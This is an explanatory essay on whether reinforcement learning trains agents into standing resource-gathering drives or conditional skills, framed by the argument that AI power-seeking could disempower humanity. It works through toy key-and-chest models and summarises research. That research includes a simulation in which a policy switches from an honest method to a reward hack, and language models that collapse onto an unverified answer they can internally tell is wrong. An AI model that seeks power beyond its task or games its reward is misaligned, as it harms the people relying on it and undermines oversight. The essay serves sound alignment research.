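# When a broadly useful heuristic fails: does training produce conditional skills or standing drives?

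## What separates a standing drive from a conditional skill?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that scores how well it did. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The method became well known through game-playing systems, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes it as a standard stage in training language models.

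Gathering resources and keeping options open is among the most broadly useful heuristics, or learned tendencies to act in a certain way. Across very different tasks, an agent can do more with more money, fuel or time, and it can recover from a mistake if it has kept its options open. Researchers disagree about what training produces in this case. Some expect a standing drive, a tendency to gather resources or keep options open whether or not doing so serves the current goal. Others expect a conditional skill, which is the same behaviour produced only where the context or the goal makes it useful.

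The disagreement bears on a well-known worry about advanced AI, the argument from power-seeking. As Thorstad describes it in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the argument holds that artificial agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power, and in doing so would disempower humanity and cause an existential catastrophe. An agent with a standing drive would gather power even on a small task that did not require it. An agent with a conditional skill would do so only if its goal called for power, so its goal would matter a great deal.

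### Keys, chests and credit

An agent moves through a series of rooms. Every room holds a key, and some also hold a locked chest. The agent earns 10 points for opening a chest, but fetching a key takes time worth 3 points, and keys do not carry over to the next room. The agent's policy is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. At the start of training, the agent is equally likely to fetch the key or walk on, whether or not the room has a chest. If it fetches the key, it opens any chest there.

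An action's advantage is how much better it did than the policy's average in the same situation. In a room with a chest, fetching the key nets 7 points and walking on nets 0. The policy does each half the time, so it averages 3.5 and fetching has an advantage of +3.5. The algorithm then makes fetching more likely in rooms like that one. In a room with no chest, fetching nets −3 and walking on nets 0, so the average is −1.5. Fetching has an advantage of −1.5, and the algorithm makes it less likely.

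Credit assignment is the part of learning that determines which actions and internal computations a reward strengthens or weakens. Its effects are hard to identify here because the points arrive when the chest opens, some time after the agent picked up the key, and the agent performed many computations in between. Several computations could have led the agent to the key: "go to the yellow thing", "pick up keys", or "get the key, since there is a chest to open". Training in a few thousand more rooms with chests will not show which one it was, because all of them precede the reward and are consistent with it.

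The keys in this example represent instrumental goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) calls a goal terminal if it is an end in itself and instrumental if it is a means to an end. The paper is about reward functions that conflate the two and reward the means directly, whereas in the rooms above only opening chests is rewarded. Some instrumental goals serve almost any terminal goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) traces this observation to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and its examples include acquiring tools and resources and persuading other agents to do what one wants. Money is more widely useful than a key that opens one chest, because an agent can acquire it before knowing which terminal goal it will serve.

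Alex Turner and co-authors gave a mathematical version of this point. They defined the power of a state as its average value across a wide range of reward functions, and proved that in a wide class of environments, the optimal policies for randomly drawn reward functions tend to move towards high-power states. The theorem is about what would be best for an agent with a random goal, so it leaves open what a learning algorithm builds into an agent trained on particular tasks.

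### Two arguments from one learning rule

The case for expecting a standing drive runs as follows.

1. On most tasks, an agent that gathers resources and keeps its options open earns more reward than one that does not.
2. Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to above-average reward.
3. So training on many tasks strengthens the tendency to gather in many contexts, while it strengthens any task-specific tendency in only a few.
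4. A tendency that grew strong in many contexts carries over to new ones.
5. So the trained agent will gather in new situations, including some where gathering serves none of its other goals.

Ngo and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that, all else equal, a policy is more likely to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. Since many real-world tasks require resources, training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. Ngo and colleagues add that whatever contributes to reward on many training tasks will probably also be useful after training, for roughly the same reasons.

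The counterargument starts from the same learning rule.

1. Gathering nearly always costs something, if only time, and in some training contexts it brings nothing back.
2. In those contexts it earns less than the policy's average, so its advantage is negative.
3. The rule that strengthens the computations behind above-average reward weakens the ones behind below-average reward.
4. If the agent can tell the contexts apart, it can learn a computation that produces gathering where gathering pays and withholds it elsewhere.
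5. So the trained agent gathers where that pays and stops where it does not.

Each argument is weakest at its fourth step. The claim that a tendency "carries over to new ones" is true of many learned tendencies, but it ignores whatever training has done to limit the tendency. The counterargument covers a situation where the heuristic lowers reward only if training contains that situation and the agent can recognize it.

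The two conclusions are also closer than they look. Ngo and colleagues allow in a note that a policy might learn the goals that correlate best with reward, together with narrow exceptions for cases where the correlation fails. A drive with exceptions and a skill with a trigger can produce the same behaviour in every training room, but in an unfamiliar room the drive is on by default and the skill is off. I think the crux is fairly clearly which default training favours. One consideration from the same paper favours the drive, because a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent, as "collect keys" is shorter than "collect keys while chests remain".

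### What the agent does when the key is useless

In a chest room, both kinds of agent fetch the key, open the chest and score 7. They earn the same reward and generate the same updates, so watching them there can't tell us which is which. To find out, put the trained agent in a room with a key but no chest, where gathering the key no longer earns reward. If it fetches the key anyway, it has a standing drive, and if it walks on, it has a conditional skill. Ngo and colleagues come close to this test when they observe that, on a strict reading, pursuing a goal consistently means pursuing it even when it is not instrumentally useful, a condition only a terminal goal would meet.

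Fetching a useless key is good evidence of a standing drive only if the agent can tell that the key is useless. An agent that cannot see whether the room holds a chest may reasonably fetch the key in case it does, and an agent that expects to carry the key into later rooms may want it there. The evidence is also poor if taking the key loses the agent no points, since an agent indifferent to keys might pick one up by accident. Raising the penalty for taking the key is more informative. An agent that will give up 1 point for a useless key but not 5 has a weak drive, and one that keeps taking the key as the penalty rises has a strong one. The difference is one of degree, and an agent can have a drive for keys but not for coins.

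The test doesn't show how a policy chooses its actions. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, a 2022 report that Ngo wrote alone under the same title as the joint paper, distinguishes policies that follow heuristics from policies that pursue goals. Policies that follow heuristics go straight from a representation of the situation to an action, while policies that pursue goals represent outcomes and choose actions by the value of those outcomes. Either kind could pass or fail the test. A policy that reflexively goes for any key it sees has a standing drive but no plan, while a careful planner that values open chests will leave a useless key alone.

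One failure also doesn't show that the agent is incompetent. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which agents trained with more boxes than keys kept skilfully collecting keys when keys outnumbered boxes. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that merely happened to coincide with the intended one in training.

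### Where researchers stand

Since his work on the power theorem, Turner has argued that reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to run in similar situations, and that a trained agent does not generally aim at reward. A robot rewarded for putting trash away learns something like "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it", and the whole agent is a collection of such contextually activated heuristics. This suggests that the learned rule for keys would include a chest in its trigger, which would make it a conditional skill.

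Turner's account only suggests this, though. Turner also describes trash-collecting computations that become active in a broad range of situations and steer the agent towards a tidy future. A heuristic triggered whenever "a key is in view" also depends on context, but it is a standing drive by the test above. So the account explains why learned tendencies have triggers, but how broad those triggers are depends on the details of training. Turner has also conceded that language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. The same is presumably true of the concepts of money and influence.

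Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris have developed a more general scheme, the behavioral selection model. It treats an agent's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions, sometimes only in particular contexts. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to select it. Quite different sets of patterns can earn the highest reward, including a patchwork of narrow motives that each work in one kind of task. Prior biases in the network and the training process determine which of these sets emerges.

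These leanings favor different outcomes. A general motive may take fewer parameters to represent, while a context-specific habit is faster to compute. When an agent meets a new training task for which it has no tailored habit, training shifts influence towards motives that work in every context. But if developers use only a few reward schemes, a few narrow motives may be enough. If training never includes a case where the agent should not pursue a goal, the circuitry for recognizing such cases goes unused, and a simpler network would omit it. An instrumental goal could also become a terminal one in this way.

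Two recent works put selection of this sort into equations. *Physics of RL* (2026) models one general pattern, explicit reasoning about how to get reward, in competition with skills local to each task, and its author notes that much of the discussion would apply equally to instrumental power-seeking. Soubki and colleagues arrive at the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, whose selection term is

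change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

where *z* is how strongly a given output shows the trait and *w* is the weight that selection gives to that output. A trait that tends to accompany success spreads even if the reward never targets it, which they call trait hitchhiking, and in language models their estimates closely tracked the changes they measured. Key-fetching accompanies success in chest rooms and failure in bare ones. How far an update in one kind of room changes behaviour in the other is a further matter, transfer, and the covariance within either kind of room does not supply it.

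Ngo, by contrast, doubts that the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is sound, and draws an analogy with genes. The genes for chlorophyll could be called "terminal", since they hardly ever change and other genes evolve in ways that help pass them on. But they have no special status; they evolved early, and too much now depends on them for them to change easily. On this view, human values develop in a similar way. People start with some early values and develop strategies for achieving them, and those strategies crystallize into values that lead to further strategies. A resource-gathering habit that began as a means would then become part of what the agent values.

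One reader replied that this predicts too much. Many people work for years at a job that pays them every month and never grow to love it, and many love something the first time they try it, for no instrumental reason. Another reply offered a way to tell the two sorts of goal apart. Someone who eats spinach for health will stop on learning that it is not healthy, while someone who likes the taste will carry on. This is the same test as the room without a chest, except that a belief changes instead of the chest being absent. Ngo answered a related objection by saying that an agent cannot create a goal without making it terminal to some degree, just as a company cannot hire people without giving them some influence over its culture.

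The job example seems to show that crystallization does not always happen. It does not show that crystallization is rare, and people who keep accumulating money they will never spend seem to be examples of it.

### What the outcome depends on

A little arithmetic shows where to look. Suppose one agent always fetches the key and another fetches it only when there is a chest. Their average rewards differ by

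Σ *d*(*c*) × *L*(*c*)

summed over the costly contexts *c*, where *d*(*c*) is the share of training that takes place in context *c* and *L*(*c*) is the reward that gathering loses there. If one room in ten has no chest, the gap is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points, on an average of 6.0 for the agent with the drive and 6.3 for the agent with the skill. If every room has a chest, the gap is zero and reward gives training no reason to prefer either agent.

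The sum includes two of the factors that determine whether training produces a standing drive or a conditional skill, namely how rare the costly contexts are and how much gathering loses in them. It excludes the gains from gathering because both agents collect them. Those gains can still affect the outcome through transfer, since every update that strengthens key-fetching in a chest room may also strengthen it in a bare one. Large gains can therefore counteract the effect of small losses on training.

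The remaining factor is whether an agent can be selective. Contingency is how much the reward depends on performing the behaviour in a given context, and here it changes from room to room. The agent can respond to these changes only if it can detect something that changes with them, such as whether a chest is in sight. It can then learn a gate, a computation that switches key-fetching on or off. If chests were invisible until the agent held a key, it could not learn a gate, and fetching every key would be the best available policy whenever chests were common enough.

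## How does training discourage gathering where it costs reward?

An agent that trains in both chest rooms and bare rooms gets updates from both, and many of those updates change the same parameters. Whether a gate forms depends on their combined effect.

### One update, step by step

The simplest policy-gradient method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the algorithm runs the current policy through a whole episode, adds up the reward that followed each action, and changes the parameters to make each action more likely in proportion to that total. On its own this would strengthen any action with a positive total, even a poor one, so practitioners subtract a baseline, a reference level that does not depend on the action. The result is called the advantage. Subtracting the baseline makes the update less noisy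 without changing its average direction. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the policy's expected reward on the same prompt as the baseline that makes the update least noisy.

Suppose the agent in the earlier keys example fetches the key with probability *q* = σ(*x*), where *x* is an adjustable number and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) converts it to a probability. At the start *x* = 0, so *q* = 0.5. One update in a chest room then works as follows.

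1. Sample: the agent fetches the key.
2. Score: it nets 7 points.
3. Compare: the average in chest rooms is 3.5, so the advantage is +3.5.
4. Adjust: raising *x* makes the log-probability of fetching grow at the rate 1 − *q* = 0.5, so the push on *x* is 3.5 × 0.5 = 1.75. With a learning rate of 0.1, *x* rises to 0.175 and the probability of fetching to 54%.

If the agent had walked on instead, its advantage would have been −3.5. Raising *x* makes walking on less likely, at the rate −0.5, so the push would again have been +1.75. In a bare room the push is −0.75 whichever action the agent takes, and one update lowers the probability to 48%. In general, the average push on *x* is

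*q*(1 − *q*) × *d*

where *d* is the reward for fetching minus the reward for walking on. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* derives the version for any number of actions: each action's parameter moves by its advantage times the probability of sampling it. Language models go through much the same loop. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, the model generates completions, a reward model scores them, and an optimizer takes gradient steps on the result.

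REINFORCE credits every action that came before a reward, without working out which one earned it. *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains that this still works because bad actions sometimes get credit, but those errors cancel out over many episodes. Learning this way is slow, but the agent does eventually become less likely to fetch a useless key when fetching it lowers the reward.

### Two contexts and one shared tendency

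Now suppose that gathering gains *a* in ordinary contexts and loses *k* in costly ones, which make up a fraction *p* of training. The agent gathers with probability σ(*w*) in ordinary contexts and σ(*w* + *v*) in costly ones. Here *w* is a tendency that both contexts share, and *v* is a learned exception that only the costly contexts activate, which makes it about the simplest gate possible. If not gathering earns 0, the expected reward is

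*J* = (1 − *p*) *a* σ(*w*) − *p* *k* σ(*w* + *v*)

The slope of σ at any point *x* is σ′(*x*) = σ(*x*)(1 − σ(*x*)), the same *q*(1 − *q*) as before. It is largest at *x* = 0, where it equals 0.25, and it shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches either 0 or 1. Differentiating gives the two gradients:

∂*J*/∂*w* = (1 − *p*) *a* σ′(*w*) − *p* *k* σ′(*w* + *v*)

∂*J*/∂*v* = −*p* *k* σ′(*w* + *v*)

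The gradient for *v* is always negative, so training keeps strengthening the exception, whereas the gradient for *w* can have either sign because both gains and losses affect *w*.

If the agent has no usable cue, *v* stays at 0. The two slopes are then equal and the gradient for *w* becomes

[(1 − *p*) *a* − *p* *k*] σ′(*w*)

Its sign does not depend on *w*, so gathering either only rises or only falls during training. The agent ends up gathering in every context if *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *k*) and in none if *p* is above it. With *a* = 0.2 and *k* = 1, the break-even point is 1/6. If gathering loses reward in 5% of contexts, the agent still learns to gather in all of them, even though each loss is five times as large as each gain. In the example of the rooms with keys, where *a* = 7 and *k* = 3, the agent learns to fetch every key unless more than 70% of the rooms are bare.

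Nothing has gone wrong with the reward in this case: the agent pays the correct penalty every time it gathers in a costly context.

### Gathering rises before it falls

With a usable cue, the agent can eventually do better, but it doesn't start by doing better. Keep *a* = 0.2, *k* = 1 and *p* = 0.05, and start from *w* = *v* = 0. The first gradient is

- for *w*: (0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 1) × 0.25 = +0.035
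- for *v*: −0.05 × 1 × 0.25 = −0.0125

In contexts where gathering reduces reward, gathering depends on *w* + *v*, which increases by 0.0225, so the agent starts to gather more even there. The penalty applies from the first update, but ordinary contexts are 19 times as common and strengthen the shared tendency to gather.

Gathering in costly contexts begins to fall once

(1 − *p*) *a* σ′(*w*) < 2 *p* *k* σ′(*w* + *v*)

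The 2 appears because the penalty works through both *w* and *v*, which this model updates at the same rate. With these numbers, σ′(*w*) has to drop below about 53% of σ′(*w* + *v*). It does so when gathering in ordinary contexts nears its ceiling: there is little left to gain there, so the upward push fades. Following the exact gradient with a learning rate of 1 gives roughly this course:

| Updates | Gathering in ordinary contexts | Gathering in costly contexts |
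|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 95 | 88% | 73% |
| 230 | 92% | 50% |
| 615 | 96% | 10% |

If training stops at update 95, the agent is more likely than before training to gather where doing so reduces its reward. It would take the useless key most of the time, so by that test it has a standing drive, even though its training included both the penalty and the cue it needed to learn the exception. Developers would see no sign of this in the reward, which rises steadily from 0.07 to 0.13 over those 95 updates, out of a possible 0.19.

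The early rise happens only if costly contexts are rare enough, which at *w* = *v* = 0 means *p* < *a*/(*a* + 2*k*), or 1/11 with these numbers. If between 1/11 and 1/6 of contexts are costly, an agent with a cue would gather less in costly contexts from the first update, even though an agent without one would learn to gather everywhere.

How far the tendency spreads also depends on how much the two contexts share. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a formula for language models in which the change in a response's probability is proportional to its current probability times a sum of advantages from responses to other prompts, each weighted by a coupling term. In the two-context model, the coupling from ordinary to costly contexts is 1, and the coupling of costly contexts with themselves is 2, with 1 coming through *w* and 1 through *v*. If the network learned *v*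 more slowly than *w*, the coupling of costly contexts with themselves would be smaller, and the turn away from gathering in those contexts would come later.

Among other simplifications, the model holds *a* and *k* fixed, whereas *Physics of RL* lets each way of solving a task improve with use, so a habit can earn more reward the more the agent relies on it. The model also mixes both contexts into every update, but language-model training often alternates between objectives. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* sorts the results of such training into generalists, conditional policies and "strategy churn", depending on how easily the model can distinguish the training environments and how much pressure there is to share circuitry. If contexts where gathering reduces reward came in long blocks with no cue, something like churn would appear here, with *w* falling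 during each block and rising again afterwards.

There is some evidence that broad change also comes first, and distinctions later, in subliminal learning, where a student model picks up a teacher model's trait by training on the teacher's outputs, even when those outputs have no obvious connection with the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the early changes in the students were broad and much the same whichever trait the teacher had, and that more specific patterns came later. Those patterns were not always the right ones. Among four teachers with traits for shades of red, the one for vermilion produced a student in which red and scarlet ended up gaining more than vermilion. The students learned by imitation, with no penalty for overgeneralizing, so the result supports this order of events but provides little evidence about how reliably a penalty would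 correct overgeneralization.

### A penalty needs something to penalize

Policy-gradient methods learn from what the current policy does, so in the two-context model the penalty is multiplied by σ′(*w* + *v*). This factor is 0.25 when the agent gathers half the time in costly contexts, 0.09 when it gathers 10% of the time, and about 0.01 when it gathers 1% of the time. The penalty therefore weakens as the agent gathers less, which is why getting from 50% to 10% takes nearly 400 updates in the table.

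The training signal against gathering is equally weak at the other extreme. An agent that gathers 99% of the time in contexts where gathering lowers reward rarely tries the alternative, so it has little to compare gathering with. For example, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, draws several outputs for the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Soubki and colleagues use groups of eight, and if all eight outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. At a gathering rate of 99%, about 92% of these groups would consist entirely of gathering, so the model would learn nothing from them.

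The same goes for a behaviour that something else prevents. If a software restriction stops an agent from acquiring extra permissions during training, the agent never loses reward for acquiring them, so no penalty weakens the tendency.

As gathering becomes rare in costly contexts, the penalty weakens and those contexts stop pulling down *w*. By update 615 the shared tendency to gather is stronger than ever, but *v* offsets it when the cue is present. The agent has learned a drive with an exception, so it will gather 96% of the time in a costly context where the cue is missing.

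A network could also learn the reverse gate, in which the agent gathers with probability σ(*w*) in contexts where gathering reduces reward and σ(*w* + *v*) in ordinary ones. The cue would then mark places where gathering increases reward, as a visible chest does. The early overgeneralization would be worse, because the whole of the first +0.035 would apply where gathering reduces reward. Long training would eventually push *w* down until the agent gathered only when it saw the cue, so gathering would become a triggered skill. Reward cannot separate the two agents once they behave alike in training, so which one develops depends on which cue is easier for the network to use and on its existing tendencies.

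Geodesic's simulations suggest that initial inclinations matter a great deal. When two actions earn the same reward, the one that starts out more likely gets larger updates and pulls further ahead. Geodesic proves that under the exact gradient the ratio between their probabilities keeps growing, provided that some worse action is also available. The same happens with two motives that produce identical behaviour in training. Runs that started with different mixtures of motives looked alike throughout training, then behaved differently in a new situation.

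In another of these simulations, an honest way of doing a task works 80% of the time and a hack always works. If the hack is rare enough at the start, the policy first learns to be honest because it so seldom samples the hack, but after many more updates it switches to the hack. Longer training makes the behaviour worse here but better in the two-context model. In both cases, the behaviour halfway through training is a poor guide to where it will end up. Geodesic stresses that these are toy models and do not prove that language models behave the same way.

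### Storing value on the key

So far the agent has learned from the reward it eventually received. Many algorithms learn from predictions of reward instead, and this is a second way a standing drive can form.

*The Credit Assignment Problem* describes how John Holland's classifier systems, which date from the 1970s, rewarded small rules for good outputs. Each rule then passed some of its reward back to the rules that had activated it, so credit reached earlier steps in the chain. But parasitic rules could accumulate reward by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves.

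Actor-critic methods pass credit back to earlier actions in a more principled way. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of the total future reward from the current situation. If the reward from an action plus the new estimate is higher than the old estimate, the algorithm treats the action as good. Once the critic has learned that having the key tends to lead to the chest's reward, picking up the key raises the estimate, so the algorithm can reinforce that action before the chest opens.

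Suppose that nine rooms in ten have a chest, that the agent fetches the key half the time, and that the critic cannot tell the two kinds of room apart. Holding a key is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points on average. Being in a room with the choice still to make is worth half of 9 − 3, which is 3. When the agent fetches the key in a bare room, its estimated advantage is

−3 + 9 − 3 = +3

The true figure is −1.5. The algorithm therefore strengthens key-fetching in the rooms where it loses points, even if the actor can detect that there is no chest. The estimate drops from 9 to 0 one step later, when the agent leaves the room. If the algorithm evaluates each action only by the change that immediately follows it, it penalizes leaving the room instead of fetching the key.

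Including the chest in the critic's input will fix this. A key is then worth 10 in a chest room and 0 in a bare one, so the estimated advantage of fetching in a bare room is −3 + 0 + 1.5 = −1.5, the correct value. More training in the same rooms will not help a critic without that input, because 9 is the correct average across those rooms.

Cached value can stay conditional on the goal only if the critic receives as input the goal and whatever else determines whether the resource is useful. Training also has to vary the goal enough that ignoring it causes prediction errors. If every goal in training requires money, a critic that assigns value to money regardless of the goal predicts reward just as well as one that does so only when the goal requires it, so there are no errors to correct. The trained agent may then still value money when it first gets a task where money is useless.

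The critic's influence also depends on the algorithm. Methods that wait for the full reward before updating rely less on the critic, and GRPO has no critic. It uses the group's average reward as its baseline and gives every token in an output the same advantage. A model trained this way therefore can't learn to value resources through a critic, though it could still come to represent their worth somewhere in its network. The critic has the most influence on an agent that keeps using it after training, for instance to compare the outcomes of possible plans, because the value the critic assigns to the key then directly affects the agent's choices.

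### Selection within contexts and on average

We can use the Price equation to track a trait such as gathering without knowing anything about the parameters behind it. Soubki and colleagues derive the equation for training. Let the trait score *z* be 1 if the agent gathers and 0 if it does not, and let *T* be the average of *z* over the outputs the policy might produce. An update multiplies the probability of each input-output pair by some factor ω. Probabilities sum to 1 before and after the update, so E[ω], the average of ω under the old policy, is 1.

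After the update, the average trait is E[ω(*z* + Δ*z*)], where Δ*z* is any change in the score of the same output. Subtracting the old average gives

Δ*T* = E[ω*z*] − E[*z*] + E[ωΔ*z*]

Since E[ω] = 1, the first two terms are the covariance of ω and *z*, and so

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *z*) + E[ωΔ*z*]

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive if the update raised the probability of outputs with the trait more than that of outputs without it. The second term, transmission, is zero for any trait visible in the output, because an update can't change whether the agent gathers in a given output. Transmission matters for internal traits, such as the strength of some pattern of activity in the network, since the same output may produce a different pattern once the parameters have changed. In biology, transmission includes mutation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*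 (2026) uses the equation to show that even average fitness need not rise over time, and that an increase is guaranteed only when mutation rates are very low.

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, where they could calculate everything exactly. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. The trait they tracked had no effect on reward, but it was more common among good actions in some runs and among bad ones in others. It spread in the first case and declined in the second, and the equation reproduced these changes. In language models, they applied the equation to a tendency to follow users' hints and to internal features. For the features, they trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, which kept transmission at zero. The estimated changes in the features had a correlation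 of 0.98 with the measured ones.

In the artificial policy, though, the trait had the same statistical relation to quality on every prompt, which is not true of gathering. If the mix of contexts stays fixed, ω averages 1 within each context as well, and the covariance splits neatly:

Cov(ω, *z*) = (1 − *p*) Cov_ordinary(ω, *z*) + *p* Cov_costly(ω, *z*)

With *p* = 0.05, ordinary contexts have 19 times the weight of costly ones. Between updates 95 and 230 in the table, gathering falls from 73% to 50% in costly contexts and rises from 88% to 92% in ordinary ones, so the average over all contexts rises from 87.6% to 90.3%. Anyone who tracked only the average would conclude that training was making the agent more inclined to gather, when it was learning to gather less where gathering costs reward. The average also rises before update 95, but then gathering is spreading to costly contexts too.

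The remedy is to compute the covariance separately for contexts where gathering reduces reward, which requires identifying those contexts and sampling enough of them. A random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain only about 50 from these contexts. Even then, the result would combine the penalty's direct effect with any spillover from ordinary contexts, because ω measures how far each probability moved, not why. Soubki and colleagues call their method accounting rather than forecasting, since calculating ω requires the updated policy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses causes with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework intended to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

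## Can the learner tell when gathering will fail?

The gate *v* in the two-context model can form only under two conditions, neither of which is guaranteed: the costly contexts must contain a feature the network can detect, and training must lead the network to rely on that feature.

Contingency, a term that researchers on animal learning also use, has a simple formula. For gathering in context *c* it is

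*C*(*c*) = E[reward | gather, *c*] − E[reward | do not gather, *c*]

where E stands for the expected value. In the rooms with keys, the contingency of fetching is +7 where there is a chest and −3 where there is none. A conditional skill needs the contingency to change sign between contexts. If fetching the key were worth 7 points in some rooms and 2 in others, an agent that always fetched it would lose nothing. The agent also needs a cue, something in its input that varies with the contingency, and using the cue has to be worth the cost.

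### What a cue is worth

As before, suppose gathering gains *a* in ordinary contexts and loses *k* in a fraction *p* of contexts. An agent that always gathers earns (1 − *p*)*a* − *pk* on average, one that never gathers earns 0, and one that gathers only where it pays earns (1 − *p*)*a*. Compared with the better of the two unconditional policies, a perfect cue is therefore worth

min(*pk*, (1 − *p*)*a*)

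per context. If one room in ten has no chest, this is the 0.3-point gap calculated earlier. An agent that must spend time worth 0.5 points looking for the chest does better to fetch every key without looking. If half the rooms have no chest, the cue is worth 1.5 points and the agent should look.

An unreliable cue can be useless even if checking it takes no effort. Suppose a quick glance gives the right answer 90% of the time in both kinds of room. In 100 rooms, ten of them bare, an agent relying on the glance would correctly identify nine bare rooms and mistake nine chest rooms for bare ones. Leaving the key in all 18 would save 27 points but lose 63, so the best policy is to ignore the glance. Someone who knew how accurate the glance was might see the agent ignore it and conclude that the agent had a standing drive, when it was only doing what scores best on average.

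A network can also have the information but get no reward for using it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small language models on tasks where a checker could verify only one of two verdicts. On code, the model could call a program buggy and give an input meant to make it fail, which earned a reward of *r* if the input worked, or call the program correct, which earned *b* without any check. On a correct program, "correct" was always the better answer. On a buggy program, "buggy" earned *fr* on average, where *f* is how often the model's inputs worked. So if *fr* is less than *b*, "correct" has the higher expected reward on every program, and the model gains nothing by telling the programs apart.

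Across seven conditions, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run with *fr*/*b* above 1 collapsed to the unchecked verdict. Below 1, models collapsed unless training raised their success rate quickly enough. The logic puzzles asked whether a statement followed from given facts and rules, and the collapsed models answered "yes" to nearly all of them. The reward no longer favoured acting on the difference between the two kinds of puzzle, but a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, could still detect it. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted the probe before reinforcement learning, and in ten collapsed models it scored between 0.92 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

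In one further run, they trained a code model only on buggy programs, with a reward that favoured calling them buggy. Before training, the model could tell correct programs from buggy ones reasonably well, and it called 80% of the correct ones correct. By step 30, it called none of them correct.

The logic puzzles also provide some evidence for the order of events in the two-context model, because a shared tendency moved first and the models recovered the distinction between the two kinds of puzzle later. Before reinforcement learning, an update on either kind moved the verdict on both by almost the same amount, as if it were changing a single tendency. In runs a little above the threshold, accuracy on puzzles where the answer was "no" began at 99%, fell to 84–94%, and then recovered to 94–98%.

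### Giving the agent its goal

Looking for a chest takes time, but some agents receive the cue they need without searching. A goal-conditioned policy takes both the situation and the goal as inputs and gives the probability of each action as π(*action* | *situation*, *goal*). Suppose that at the start of each room the agent receives one of two goals, "open the chest" or "reach the exit", and scores only for that goal. In a room with a chest, fetching the key then has a contingency of +7 under the chest goal and −3 under the exit goal. The goal input separates the two cases perfectly, so the gate could be a single connection from that input to the tendency to fetch keys, which is about the simplest gate an agent could have. A language model that receives instructions before acting is in much the same position.

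As with the critic, though, this works only if training includes goals that do not require keys. The same problem can arise within a single long task if its early stages are the same for every goal. Mutual information measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching the agent's actions, and it is zero while the agent gathers supplies that every goal requires.

Longer tasks seem to make this worse. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) measured how strongly a policy's actions respond to small changes in the goal and in the current state. As the training horizon grew, sensitivity shifted away from the goal and towards the state, even at matched distances between the two, in both imitation learning and reinforcement learning. The goals were target states unrelated to resources, and switching from "open the chest" to "reach the exit"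 is a larger change than those the paper tested. Still, gathering resources tends to be most useful in long tasks, and the counterargument is weaker if the goal also has the least influence on the agent's actions in those tasks.

Some researchers deliberately limit an agent's access to its goal. *InfoBot* (2019) trains a goal-conditioned policy to maximize reward minus a charge for the goal information it uses, roughly

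E[reward] − β × *I*(*action*; *goal* | *situation*)

where *I* is mutual information and β sets the price. The agent learns to follow a default in most situations and to use its goal mainly in "decision states", where the goal changes what it should do. *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2020) goes further and has the agent decide whether to access the costly information at all. The paper compares this with research on people that contrasts a cheap, habitual system with a slower, controlled one.

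If gathering were the default in such an agent, it would consult its goal only in the kinds of situation where, during training, whether to gather had depended on the goal. In an unfamiliar situation where gathering was useless, it might never check. Ordinary training does not penalize a network for reading its inputs, but networks tend to learn simple rules, which can have a similar effect.

### Why "always gather" tends to come first

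The optimal constant solution is the best answer a network can give if it must give the same answer to every input. For squared error, it is the average of the correct answers. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that networks learn something close to this solution before they learn to tell inputs apart. They proved this for deep linear networks with bias terms (adjustable constants added to a layer's output). They also observed it in image-recognition networks and in people who practised a categorization task over three days.

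This happens because a bias term is active on every example and so is trained on all of them, while a connection from a particular cue is trained only on examples where that cue appears. These networks learned from correct answers, not rewards, but the shared tendency *w* has the same advantage over the exception *v*. If gathering is harmful in less than the break-even share of contexts, the best constant policy is to gather everywhere.

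How long a network stays with the simple rule depends on how much the exception adds. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of describing the training data in as few bits as possible. A rule costs *L* bits to describe, plus *D* extra bits for each of *N* training examples because its predictions are imperfect. The total is

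*L* + *N* × *D*

and a learner that minimizes this total switches from a simple rule to a complex one when *N* exceeds the difference in *L* divided by the difference in *D*. Suppose "gather unless there is no chest" takes 1,000 more bits to describe than "gather", and saves 0.05 bits per example. The switch then comes at 20,000 examples. If the exception saves only 0.005 bits per example, it comes at 200,000.

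Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. Networks had to decide whether a digit was above or below five, and could use either its shape or its colour. Colour was easier to learn but less reliable. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more. Across a range of such tasks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

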